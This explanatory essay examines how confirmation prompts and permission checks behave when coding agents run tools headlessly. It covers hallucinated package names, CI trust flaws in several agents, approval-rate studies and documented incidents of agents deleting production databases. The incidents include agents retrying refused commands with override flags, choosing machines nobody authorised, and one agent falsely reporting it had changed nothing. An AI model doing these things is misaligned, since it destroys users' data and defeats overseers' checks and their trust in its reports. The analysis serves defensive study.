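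Some of the downloads come from security scanners and mirrors, which fetch every new release. They add 60 to 100 downloads per version, so a package with about a hundred downloads may have had no users. These automatic downloads can't explain tens of thousands of downloads unless a package had hundreds of versions. Eriksen also reports a one-day peak of 4,236, but this is probably a weekly figure, since the chart shows weekly downloads and the article elsewhere puts the peak at about 4,000 machines per week.

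The download numbers don't identify who ran the commands. Eriksen suggests either CI jobs or developers. CI seems somewhat more likely, because a laptop usually downloads a package once and then reuses the cached copy, while a build server that starts clean downloads it for every job. If so, ordinary scripts, not agents, triggered many of these downloads without a prompt.

### A package that a model invented

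In a later investigation, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name `react-codeshift` to a change made to a public GitHub project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents load for particular tasks. A language model had generated them, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`.

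The package did not exist. The model seems to have merged the names of two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The mistake then spread as people copied the file. About 100 people had copies of the project with the file in its original place, one user copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

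The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents, because unused placeholder packages normally drop to zero once the scanners have finished. This is plausible, since the command appeared mostly in files meant for agents. But the evidence is only twelve downloads, and a person testing a skill could have caused some of them.

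Neither investigation shows that a particular install came from a shell without a terminal. The registry counts downloads, and Eriksen had no logs from the machines that made them. V.M.'s team has better evidence that such packages run, but V.M. doesn't describe the shells involved. In January 2024 the team found a script in a company's public code that called a missing package through npx. The team registered the name and demonstrated that its own code ran. The company first dismissed the report, then paid $30,000 after the team's packages sent back harmless data.

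The closest example is a build log in *Typescript*, a thread on the hosting company Render's forum. The job ran `npx tsc` to start the TypeScript compiler and got a message from an unrelated package called `tsc`. But the log doesn't show whether npx had just downloaded the package or found it already installed, and it shows no sign that an agent was involved.

### Do all package runners ask?

Eriksen describes the agent in the react-codeshift case as seeing npx's question and pressing y. Eriksen also writes that npx and its equivalents for other package managers, `bunx`, `pnpm dlx` and `yarn dlx`, "all prompt before installing".

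npx asks before installing a missing package when it runs at a terminal outside CI and the caller hasn't passed a flag that skips the prompt. It could also ask when an agent runs it on a pseudo-terminal, as Codex can. In Claude Code's ordinary shell, npx doesn't show the prompt, so the agent can't answer it.

The documentation for the other three doesn't support the claim even for people:

- pnpm's *pnx*, named after a newer alias of `pnpm dlx`, describes fetching the package and running it, with no question about the package itself.
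- Yarn describes downloading whichever package has the command's name. The only options listed choose a different package or shorten the output.
- Bun describes `bunx` as a way to "auto-install and run packages". It lists a `--no-install` option but nothing like `--yes`, which it would probably need if it asked.

One of the 237 repositories had replaced `npx` with `bunx` in the invented command. A person running that version in a terminal would apparently have got no install prompt, so an agent running it doesn't lose one.

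pnpm does ask about something else. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, and pnpm skips those of a tool's dependencies (the other packages it needs) until someone approves them. It asks for that approval only at an interactive terminal. Without one, the scripts stay switched off, so pnpm fails closed on this point. But it lets the requested package run its own scripts by default, which is the package that matters if the name is wrong.

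pnpm and Bun can also refuse packages published too recently. That would stop a name that an attacker registered an hour ago, but an attacker who claims an invented name can simply wait.

### Would a person have said no?

Losing the prompt matters little if people would approve the same installations anyway. Eriksen says of `mikro-orm-esm`, "I would've just hit y." The prompt doesn't show who published the package or when. Legitimate tools trigger it too, so people get used to approving it, as they do with other routine dialogs.

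The prompt probably helps most with typos, the problem npm designed it for. Someone who types `npx depcuise` for a tool they have already installed doesn't expect an installation, so the prompt surprises them and shows them the misspelled name. It is less likely to help someone who copies a wrong name from documentation, because they expect to install something and have no reason to doubt the name.

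People can also make this mistake with security tools. LavaMoat's package for controlling install scripts is named `@lavamoat/allow-scripts`. Its *allow-scripts* instructions warn that `npx allow-scripts` will therefore try to fetch a different package if LavaMoat's isn't installed, and recommend adding `--no-install`, an older spelling of `--no`.

Agents probably make few typos, but language models invent package names. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, another Aikido article, summarises a 2025 study that tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples. About 38% of the invented names combined real ones, as `react-codeshift` does, and 51% were entirely made up. A model that has just invented a name may not notice the mistake when a warning repeats it.

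V.M. goes further, claiming that an agent "will not question whether that package should exist", but doesn't report a test. The closest thing to a test is an account of an agent using the wrong version of a package. In Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026), a developer advocate describes an agent that ran npx without specifying a version to create a project for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform. The newest release, 1.23.0, didn't support the machine's version of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript tools, so npm picked version 1.11.0, from July 2020, which did. The agent knew that 1.23.0 was the latest, but it saw that the command had succeeded and moved on.

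The prompt would have helped here if the person had read it, because it includes the version number. The warning that npx prints without a terminal also includes the number. Microsoft doesn't say whether the agent's shell had a terminal or whether either message appeared, so this isn't evidence that the agent ignored the warning. It does show an agent failing to compare what it got with what it knew, which it would have to do to benefit from a warning, though this is a single case.

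### What npm 12 changes

Most of the large attacks on npm users since 2025 used install scripts, which ran as soon as someone installed an infected package. npm 12, released in July 2026, skips these scripts unless someone has approved them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) from GitHub, which owns npm. A project keeps its approvals in `package.json`, but npx doesn't use that file, so callers have to pass `--allow-scripts` with the package's name or save the permission in their user settings.

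Unlike the npx prompt, this protection doesn't depend on a terminal. If an agent runs `npx` with the right package name and one of the tool's dependencies contains a malicious install script, npm 12 skips the script just as it would for a person.

npm 12's default block on install scripts does much less against a wrong name. Durnas, in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*, writes that under the new default a poisoned package "sits there as inert files". That is true of `npm install` until something uses the package. According to Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits*, malicious code can still run when a program loads the package, and npx runs the package immediately. If an attacker owned `depcruise`, npm 12 would block the package's install script, but npx would then run the attacker's `depcruise`.

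A stricter setting, `strict-allow-scripts`, makes the whole installation fail if any package has an unapproved script. It wouldn't stop an attacker who puts malicious code in the command instead of an install script. It can also block legitimate tools. ApostropheCMS, which makes software for managing websites, warns that its one-line setup command fails for people who have turned the setting on globally.

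The `--no` option does stop npx from installing a package when the name is wrong. With or without a terminal, `npx --no depcruise src` runs the tool if it is already on the machine and otherwise ends with an error that names the missing package. Eriksen recommends the flag's older spelling, `--no-install`.

The agent might then try to install the package itself, and `npm install` doesn't ask the user to confirm the name, even when a person runs it in a terminal. Durnas gives the example of `unused-imports`, a malicious package whose name resembles that of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. If a model picks the wrong name, only the harness asks for confirmation, and the command it shows the user looks ordinary.

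## Do a coding agent's own safety prompts survive headless mode?

Coding agents are command-line tools too, and they normally ask the user questions. In headless mode, a script or CI job starts the agent with its instructions on the command line, and there may be nobody to answer. For example, `claude -p "Fix the failing tests"` runs Claude Code until the work is finished, prints the result and exits.

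The developers of these agents therefore face the same choice as the developers of `rm` and Pulumi, and they must make it for each of the two kinds of question an agent asks.

### Trusting a folder, allowing a command

A project can contain settings for a coding agent alongside its code, and some of those settings make the harness run programs automatically. A hook is a command that the harness runs at set moments, such as the end of a session. An MCP (Model Context Protocol) server is a program that gives the agent extra tools. Someone who downloads a stranger's project and starts an agent in it could end up running the stranger's hooks. Several agents therefore show a workspace trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder, before they load its settings.

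The permission prompt concerns a single action. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's Manual mode the harness runs a set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `git status`, without prompting. Before it edits a file or runs most other commands, it prompts the user, who can approve the action once or allow it from then on.

Permission prompts can't make up for a missing trust prompt. They appear when the model requests an action, but the harness runs a project's hooks without any request from the model.

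### Gemini CLI trusted the folder by itself

According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, when the user hasn't trusted a folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's `.env` files, doesn't connect to MCP servers and doesn't load custom commands. It also asks before running any tool, even if the user has turned on automatic approval everywhere else. The trust dialog points out risky project settings, such as those that approve certain tools automatically or disable the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach.

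Until April 2026, headless runs had no such protection. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the current folder in CI and loaded its configuration and environment variables, according to Google's security advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The advisory gives the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0.

The advisory's main example is a CI job that uses Gemini CLI to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. On a public project, almost anyone can submit one. The job downloads the proposed files, including any Gemini CLI settings, and starts the agent in that folder. Harmful environment variables in those settings could then let an attacker run code on the build machine.

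A person who opened the same files at a keyboard would have seen the trust dialog first. The dialog was missing in headless mode, where strangers were most likely to have written the files. The sandbox didn't stop the commands either, because they ran before it started, according to a Novee report quoted by The Hacker News. Novee is a security firm that had alerted Google to the problem.

The advisory also covers a flaw in Gemini CLI's `--yolo` option, which approves the agent's actions automatically. Users can combine this option with an allowlist of commands the agent may run. In earlier versions, `--yolo` ignored the details of that list, so a rule that allowed only `echo`, a command that prints text, allowed every shell command. Google had recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort bug reports from the public. Such reports can contain prompt injection, which is text written to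 make an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

Both flaws affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1, the preview version 0.40.0-preview.2, and versions before 0.1.22 of `run-gemini-cli`, which runs the agent on GitHub's CI service. Since the fix, `--yolo` follows the allowlist, and headless runs don't load a folder's settings until someone has explicitly trusted the folder. A job can trust the folder by setting `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to `true`.

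As with Pulumi 2.0, this change from failing open to failing closed could break existing jobs. According to OSV's text, some workflows "may fail silently" if they depended on `--yolo` allowing more than the list did.

The new variable works like a skip flag and has the same weakness. A developer sets it once in a CI job, and it then applies to every later pull request. For jobs that take untrusted input, Google advises developers to follow its hardening guidance and then set the variable. The trust check no longer blocks anything after that, so protection against a harmful pull request depends on how well the developer followed the guidance.

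### Claude Code answers its two prompts differently

Claude Code also skips the trust dialog in headless mode, and Anthropic documents this as normal behaviour. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *How we approach security* already noted that `-p` disables trust verification. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation adds that a `-p` run uses the hooks in the project's settings file and connects to the MCP servers listed in the project, "even in a folder you've never trusted".

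By contrast, if a command from the model needs approval and the caller hasn't set up a program to answer permission prompts, Claude Code refuses to run it.

Suppose a project contains a script called `tidy.sh` and a hook that runs it at the end of each session. Someone downloads the project and starts Claude Code there in headless mode:

```
claude -p "Summarise this project"      # nobody has trusted this folder

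the model asks to run ./tidy.sh         denied
the project's hook runs ./tidy.sh       runs, with no question
```

So in headless mode, the same program refuses a command its own model chose but runs that command if it is in a stranger's settings file. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid breaking jobs that depend on their project's hooks and servers, the way Google's fix broke jobs that relied on automatic trust.

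The risk depends on who wrote the files. A developer who runs `claude -p` on their own project loses almost nothing without the trust dialog, since they would have accepted it anyway. A job that runs it on strangers' pull requests faces much the same risk as the jobs in Google's advisory.

One protection may remain in headless mode. A project's settings can include allow rules, which let the model run certain commands without asking. Anthropic says Claude Code ignores allow rules in a settings file committed to the project until the user trusts the folder. If that also holds for `-p` runs, a stranger can't use a project's allow rules to approve the model's commands, though the project's hooks can still run commands of their own.

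### Two options that make headless runs stricter

The `--bare` option closes the trust gap by making Claude Code ignore most of the settings it would otherwise find. It skips the project's instruction file, along with hooks, MCP servers, plugins and skills from both the project and the user's own configuration. Callers can supply what they need with separate options. Anthropic recommends `--bare` for scripts and plans to make it the default for `-p`.

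`--bare` doesn't change the permission rules. The model can still ask to run shell commands and edit files, and Claude Code still denies whatever would need approval. But a `--bare` run won't load a personal hook that a developer has written to block dangerous commands, just as a harness that skips `~/.bashrc` won't load an alias for `rm`. The option also stops Claude Code from using a subscription login, so some callers will need an API key before they can switch.

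The other option, `--permission-prompts none`, makes Claude Code deny anything that would have prompted, unless the user has a hook that allows it. The name is misleading because it sounds like a flag that approves everything. The option matters most when the caller has connected another program that answers permission requests. Without the option, the run waits for that program, which may be waiting for a person who is away.

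With no such program, Claude Code denies these requests anyway. The option then adds a message telling the model that nobody can approve the request and that it shouldn't try again. It also removes tools that need a person's answer, such as the one for asking the user questions.

When Claude Code denies a command, the model continues without it, so the run could presumably exit with status 0 even if the denied step was important. A script that checks only the exit status would not detect the denial. The detailed output format lists the denied requests at the end, but the default format is plain text.

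Earlier versions of Claude Code reject `--permission-prompts` as an unknown option. That stops a job on an old version before the agent does anything.

### Cursor, Roo Code and Codex

Cursor's agent has a separate option for each prompt. According to Cursor's November 2026 reference, `--trust` trusts the folder without prompting and works only in headless mode. `--approve-mcps` approves all MCP servers, and `--force` allows commands "unless explicitly denied". The `--trust` option suggests that a headless run doesn't trust a folder by default, although the reference doesn't cover what happens without it.

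Separate options have the same advantage as Shopify's two replacements for `--force`, since a job can accept a project's settings without also approving every command the model generates. But it is hard to tell what the agent's `--force` option covers from its name, and harder from its other name, `--yolo`. The name of the headless option, `--print`, suggests that it only affects output, but according to the reference it gives the agent access to all tools, including the shell.

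In Roo Code, another coding agent, the `-y` flag approves all file changes, commands and MCP actions, according to its *Usage Modes* as of March 2026. Without `-y`, the agent still needs manual approval, even if the caller has turned off its full-screen interface.

Roo Code also has a rule for questions that need more than a yes. If the model asks a question during a `-y` run and nobody types anything within 60 seconds, the agent takes the first suggested response. This resembles a tool that takes the default at a prompt, except that the question and its suggestions come up during the run, so nobody could have reviewed the default beforehand. A model that asks "Which database should I reset?" could get whichever answer is listed first.

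The same page includes a sample script that adds `-y` whenever the `CI` variable is `true`. If a developer ran a copy of the script on a laptop where that variable was set, perhaps to suppress pnpm's prompts, it would also turn off the agent's permission prompts.

Codex relies less on confirmation prompts. Its headless command, `codex exec`, runs in a read-only sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so a command that tries to write a file fails whether or not anyone is there. The caller has to pass `--sandbox workspace-write` to let the agent edit the project, or `--sandbox danger-full-access` to remove all limits.

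Codex has a separate setting for when it stops to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends `never` for non-interactive runs. With a tool like Pulumi, never asking would mean approving everything in advance, but in Codex the sandbox still limits what the agent can do unless someone adds `danger-full-access`.

`codex exec` also refuses to start outside a Git repository unless the caller adds `--skip-git-repo-check`. OpenAI says this is to prevent destructive changes, presumably because Git lets people recover earlier versions of files, but the check doesn't protect a remote database.

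| Agent and headless command | The folder's own settings | Commands that need permission | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 | Loaded automatically | `--yolo` allowed all of them, even with a narrower allowlist | April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.1 | Ignored until someone trusts the folder | `--yolo` follows the allowlist | April 2026 |
| Claude Code, `-p` | Hooks run and servers connect | Denied unless the caller has allowed them | September 2026 |
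| Claude Code, `-p --bare` | Mostly ignored | Denied unless the caller has allowed them | September 2026 |
| Cursor, `--print` | `--trust` accepts them | `--force` allows all except those explicitly denied | November 2026 |
| Roo Code, `-y` | No separate question listed | Approved | March 2026 |
| Codex, `codex exec` | Loads the project's command rules unless told not to | Limited by a read-only sandbox | June 2026 |

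LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, is stricter about hooks in its own coding agent, `dcode`. According to its August 2026 code reference, headless runs need an explicit opt-in before they execute a project's hooks. Trusting a folder in an earlier interactive session isn't enough, because that "must not silently qualify" a later headless run. The agent also checks trust again whenever it moves to a different folder, so trust in one project can't carry over to another.

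### Does the harness ask in the tool's place?

One could argue that nothing is lost when Wrangler or npx finds no terminal and skips its question, because the harness has already shown the command to the user, who could have refused it.

That is a good reply if a person reads and understands each command. A user who sees `wrangler d1 migrations apply shop` in Claude Code's permission prompt and knows that `shop` is the live database can say no, which stops the migration just as declining Wrangler's own prompt would. The harness also asks about things that most tools don't. Plain `rm` deletes a writable file without asking, but in Manual mode Claude Code asks before running it. An agent's user can therefore have more protection than someone typing the same commands by hand.

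Even so, as with npx, the harness shows only the command, while Wrangler would have listed the migrations. Approving a command also allows whatever it does. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

### How often do people say yes?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. The two figures may come from different groups of users, and models improved in between, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful.

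Like the click-through rates for browser warnings, an approval rate can't show how carefully people read, since most commands an agent proposes are probably harmless. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, and takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be partly true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to refuse `npm test`.

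Anthropic describes a more informative controlled study in the August article. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

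Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from laboratory research on habituation.

Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode had let through. That leaves 110 commands that both missed.

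The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. But the refusal rate was 5% after 50 prompts, so real users could do much better than the testers and still miss most dangerous commands.

Some evidence from real use also suggests that harmful commands get past people's approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to all use. Another AI model graded the sessions, and users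 chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Rules that answer in advance

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a program such as Python, though its wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. Allowing every Python command is almost the same as allowing every shell command, because the model can write a Python program that does whatever the shell could.

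62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Because of these rules, users can't count on the harness to ask for confirmation when the tool doesn't. Suppose a user gets tired of approving Wrangler commands and allows all of them from then on. The first few migrations add tables, but a month later the agent applies one that deletes a column. Claude Code doesn't prompt the user because the rule covers the command, and Wrangler doesn't because its standard input isn't a terminal, so the column is deleted without confirmation.

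A rule's wording can also allow more commands than its author intended. Anthropic gives the example of `Bash(git diff *)`, which allows commands that start with `git diff` followed by a space. Without the space before the asterisk, the rule would also allow `git diff-index`, a different command.

The same problem occurs in Claude Code's Accept Edits mode, even if the user hasn't added any rules. The mode automatically approves a fixed set of commands on files in the project folder, and Anthropic lists `rm` among them. An agent should therefore be able to delete even a write-protected file there without a confirmation prompt from the harness or `rm`.

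### When a classifier approves

Since August 2026, new interactive sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started in auto mode, so the classifier often decides whether an action can run instead of the user.

Like the user, the classifier has to decide before the command runs. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier also didn't receive the output of earlier commands, because output can contain prompt injection. So if a tool had just warned that it was connected to the production database, the classifier wouldn't have received the warning. By August, Anthropic had begun to supply some context separately. For example, before a Git command that could discard work, the classifier sees which changes the user hasn't committed.

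Anthropic tested the March version on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted while trying to be helpful. The classifier let about nine of them (17%) through, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

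Auto mode also suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as the one for all Python commands, so that the classifier checks those commands too. Auto mode probably adds protection for users who relied on such rules, but it removes some for those who read every command.

### Permission in a headless run

Headless runs of Claude Code (`-p`) start in Manual mode on every plan, not in auto mode. Since nobody can answer prompts, the run can do little beyond reading files until the caller allows more. The default is therefore stricter about commands in a headless run than in an interactive session.

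Few useful jobs can run that way. To let the agent fix failing tests, a caller has to allow shell commands and file edits in advance with `--allowedTools`, as Anthropic's example does. A caller can also choose auto mode. If the classifier then blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, a headless run ends, whereas an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

Colleagues can review a CI job that lets an agent run shell commands, just as they can review a script that passes `--yes` to Pulumi. The script shows them which command the flag applies to, but in the CI job they approve the use of the shell before the model has picked any commands. If the model later runs `wrangler d1 migrations apply shop`, the job's author has already approved it without knowing it would come up, and Wrangler skips its own confirmation prompt.

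## Does a refusal stop an agent?

If Wrangler failed closed, as Pulumi does, it would stop that CI job with an error and leave the database unchanged. A script normally stops on such an error, but an agent's harness passes the error back to the model, which can then write a different command.

### Errors that name the way past them

Like rustauth-cli and Pulumi, Prisma names the skip flag in the error message when it refuses to run without a terminal. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) quotes two such messages. One reads "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." The other gives `--accept-data-loss` as the flag for getting past a warning about lost data.

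With a message like that, an agent can get from a harmless request to a deletion in a few steps:

1. A user asks for a new field in the project's schema, the file that describes the database's tables.
2. The agent runs `npx prisma db push`, which changes the database to match the schema.
3. The change would also drop a column that still holds data. Nobody can answer a question about this, so the tool stops with an error that names `--accept-data-loss`.
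4. The harness gives the model this message as the result of its command.
5. The model repeats the command with the flag. The tool drops the column and returns 0, and the agent reports that the new field is ready.

Madden argues that an agent's goal is "a green exit code", meaning status 0, and that the error text contains the quickest way to get one. The example is a bug report about Claude Code, in which a request about a single schema field ended with 87 dropped tables. The project's `.env` file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for that. Madden describes the incident only briefly, without giving the exact command or saying whether the user approved the retry, so the details are uncertain.

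Madden's post also advertises Prisma 8, a new version with no reset command, so Prisma benefits from arguing that warnings don't work on agents and that tools are to blame for these losses. But most of the commands Madden criticises are Prisma's own. A company has little reason to falsely claim that its older versions suggested wiping the database, so that claim is credible. The general claim about warnings has much less support.

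People also follow such messages. Wolf added `--force-yes` to get an upgrade script through, and Bila ran the reset that Prisma suggested. But an agent can do the same within seconds, often while nobody is reading the output.

A refusal is useful even if the agent overrides it, because the second command looks different from the first. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user would see a new permission request with `--accept-data-loss` in it. If the tool went ahead without confirmation instead, the user would see only `prisma db push`, whether or not the change destroyed data. A user who has allowed all Prisma commands wouldn't see either request. And an agent instructed to prefer non-interactive commands may add the flag on its first attempt, so the tool never refuses.

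Prisma (2025) tried to stop agents from using the flag this way. Since version 6.15, the tool has looked for signs that an agent such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Cursor is running it. If it finds any, it requires explicit confirmation for `prisma migrate reset --force`. This only works if Prisma recognises the agent, and it couldn't have used Cursor's marker variable to do so in the Cursor release that lost that variable.

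### How often agents look for another way

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes two tests of what OpenAI's models do after something blocks them. Both tests take place in simulated workplaces, start just after a refusal, and compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What blocked the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past it | GPT-6 Astra tried to get past it |
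|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands in Codex | 5% of runs | 0% |
| The environment, for example with an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |

When Auto-review blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. Most of Sol's failures in that test were retries of similar commands. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited gaps in the Auto-review setup, which OpenAI had misconfigured for the test.

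A command-line tool that refuses to run is more like the environment in this comparison, since it doesn't instruct the agent to stop trying. The gap between 5% and 64% suggests that an explicit instruction helps, but the tasks also differed, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. An error that names `--force` could produce more retries than either test did, because it gives the agent a way to continue. OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

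Using a documented flag to get past a refusal is sometimes right. If a user asks an agent to reset a test database, `--force` is the right response. It is wrong only if the user didn't want the data deleted, and the agent can't learn that from the error message.

OpenAI ran the models at their highest reasoning setting and without the safeguards it uses in its products. The environment test covered mostly low-stakes situations. The percentages therefore don't predict how often agents override refusals in everyday use. The results improved a lot from one model to the next, but Astra still looked for a way around the barrier in about one run in five.

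### Doing the job without the tool

An agent can also produce the result without using the tool. `drizzle-kit generate` compares the tables described in a project's code with its earlier migrations and writes the next migration file. Like `drizzle-kit push`, it asks about possible renames.

In *Cursor cant deal with drizzle db:generate?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked Cursor's web-based agent whether this command had generated a migration file. The agent replied that it had written the file manually because the prompt "can't be answered automatically". In its example, the prompt asks whether the table `classes` is new or a renamed version of `user_classes`. The agent had based the file on the project's planning documents, schemas and two earlier migrations.

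The user tried the same thing with Claude and got a similar response at first. After the user insisted, Claude switched to Drizzle's `--custom` option, which creates and registers an empty migration file, and wrote the SQL itself. The migration didn't run when the user tried to apply it.

A Cursor employee called this a known limitation of Cloud Agents, which run in isolated virtual machines with a non-interactive terminal. The employee suggested a project rule requiring the agent to write the SQL under `--custom` and never use the interactive command. With that rule, the model always decides whether a change is a rename. If it treats a renamed table as one deletion and one addition, the migration deletes the old table's rows.

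Nobody in the thread reported losing data. A handwritten migration is safer than `--accept-data-loss` on a live database, since colleagues can read the file before anyone applies it. But they would have to know a model wrote it, and this user found out only by asking. Drizzle's newer `--hints` option would let an agent pass on a person's decision, if the agent asks for one.

### What happened to the prompt in known losses

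Agents have deleted real data, and the published cases differ in what happened to the confirmation prompt. The tool may have skipped it, the agent may have suppressed it with a flag, a person may have answered it, or there may never have been one.

#### No prompt for anyone

Prisma has a command, `migrate diff`, that compares two versions of a database's structure and reports the differences. To work out what a set of migration files would produce, it replays them in a shadow database, a disposable copy that it wipes first without asking. The caller gives the address of the shadow database with a separate option. In one case an agent ran this command:

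```bash
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

Both addresses pointed to the production database, so Prisma emptied it. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent was Claude Code, working in a spare copy of the project where someone had left a `.env` file with production credentials. Just before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported that the database was healthy and it had changed nothing. The first new user account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds after the command.

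The only account of this loss comes from Wisp, which sells software for managing blogs. It is still one of the better-documented cases, because Wisp worked from Claude Code's saved transcript of the session and checked the time against the database. Wisp doesn't say whether anyone approved the command. A person who saw `migrate diff` in a permission prompt might well have approved it, because the name sounds like a comparison.

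The same mistake happened again within weeks. *Incident 1676* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, describes a developer who gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, access to a live database for a personal project. On 28 July the agent passed that database to `migrate diff` as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The entry is based on the developer's Reddit post and two articles.

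Three users on the forum of Railway, a hosting company, also reported losing production data by passing the production database's address to this command as the shadow database. One of them, azarapersi, reported losing every table in a healthy database with 66 migrations in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*. yura250292 (2026) reported the mistake on 22 May in *Production Data Loss*, and yousefnijim described it with a database of 37 tables in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*. None of the three mentions an agent, although an agent could have written the command. Prisma did not protect any of these callers.

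PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, also lost data hosted on Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, lifeof_jer, blames Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds with one request to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service.

This case comes closest to an agent missing a protection built for people. Railway already had a feature that delayed deletions so that users could undo them, but the API request `volumeDelete` bypassed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to such requests. Railway's own explanation supports the founder's account, so the evidence is firmer than for most cases. However, the missing protection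 had nothing to do with a terminal, since a person's script that sent the same request would have deleted the data just as quickly.

#### Flags and permissions

The agent that dropped 87 tables in Madden's post probably used a flag. OpenAI describes another such case, from its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, in the model's system card. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed their worktrees (extra working copies of a Git project). OpenAI says the model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might have been lost.

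Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes, and its error message gives `--force` as the way to override this. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether the model got this error or used `--force` from the start. The summary also came from an automated monitor, though the monitor had access to the session.

In late February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the online setup of DataTalks.Club, a course platform. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was using Claude Code to update a new website, which he planned to host on the same infrastructure as the course platform. Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Grigorev went ahead.

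The agent was using Terraform, which, like Pulumi, creates and deletes cloud servers from a written description. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* records that someone restored an outdated file listing what Terraform managed, and that `terraform destroy` was then "allowed to run". The command deleted the servers, the database and its automatic snapshots, including 2.5 years of students' work. The hosting provider, AWS, later restored a snapshot. Grigorev's post, quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, confirms the main facts.

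Terraform lists what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes", unless the caller passes `-auto-approve`. If its input comes from `/dev/null`, it stops with an error. So if a deletion went ahead, either the agent passed the flag or somebody approved the deletion, and "allowed to run" could mean either.

Some users had turned off the harness's own confirmation prompts. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about Codex, collects complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported that the model deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. In every case the post found, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox. This is consistent with the sandbox preventing such losses, but the post included only public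 cases.

#### Losses that are hard to classify

Madden mentions an agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. This happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building software with AI. The freeze was an instruction, not a confirmation prompt, and Madden doesn't say which command the agent ran.

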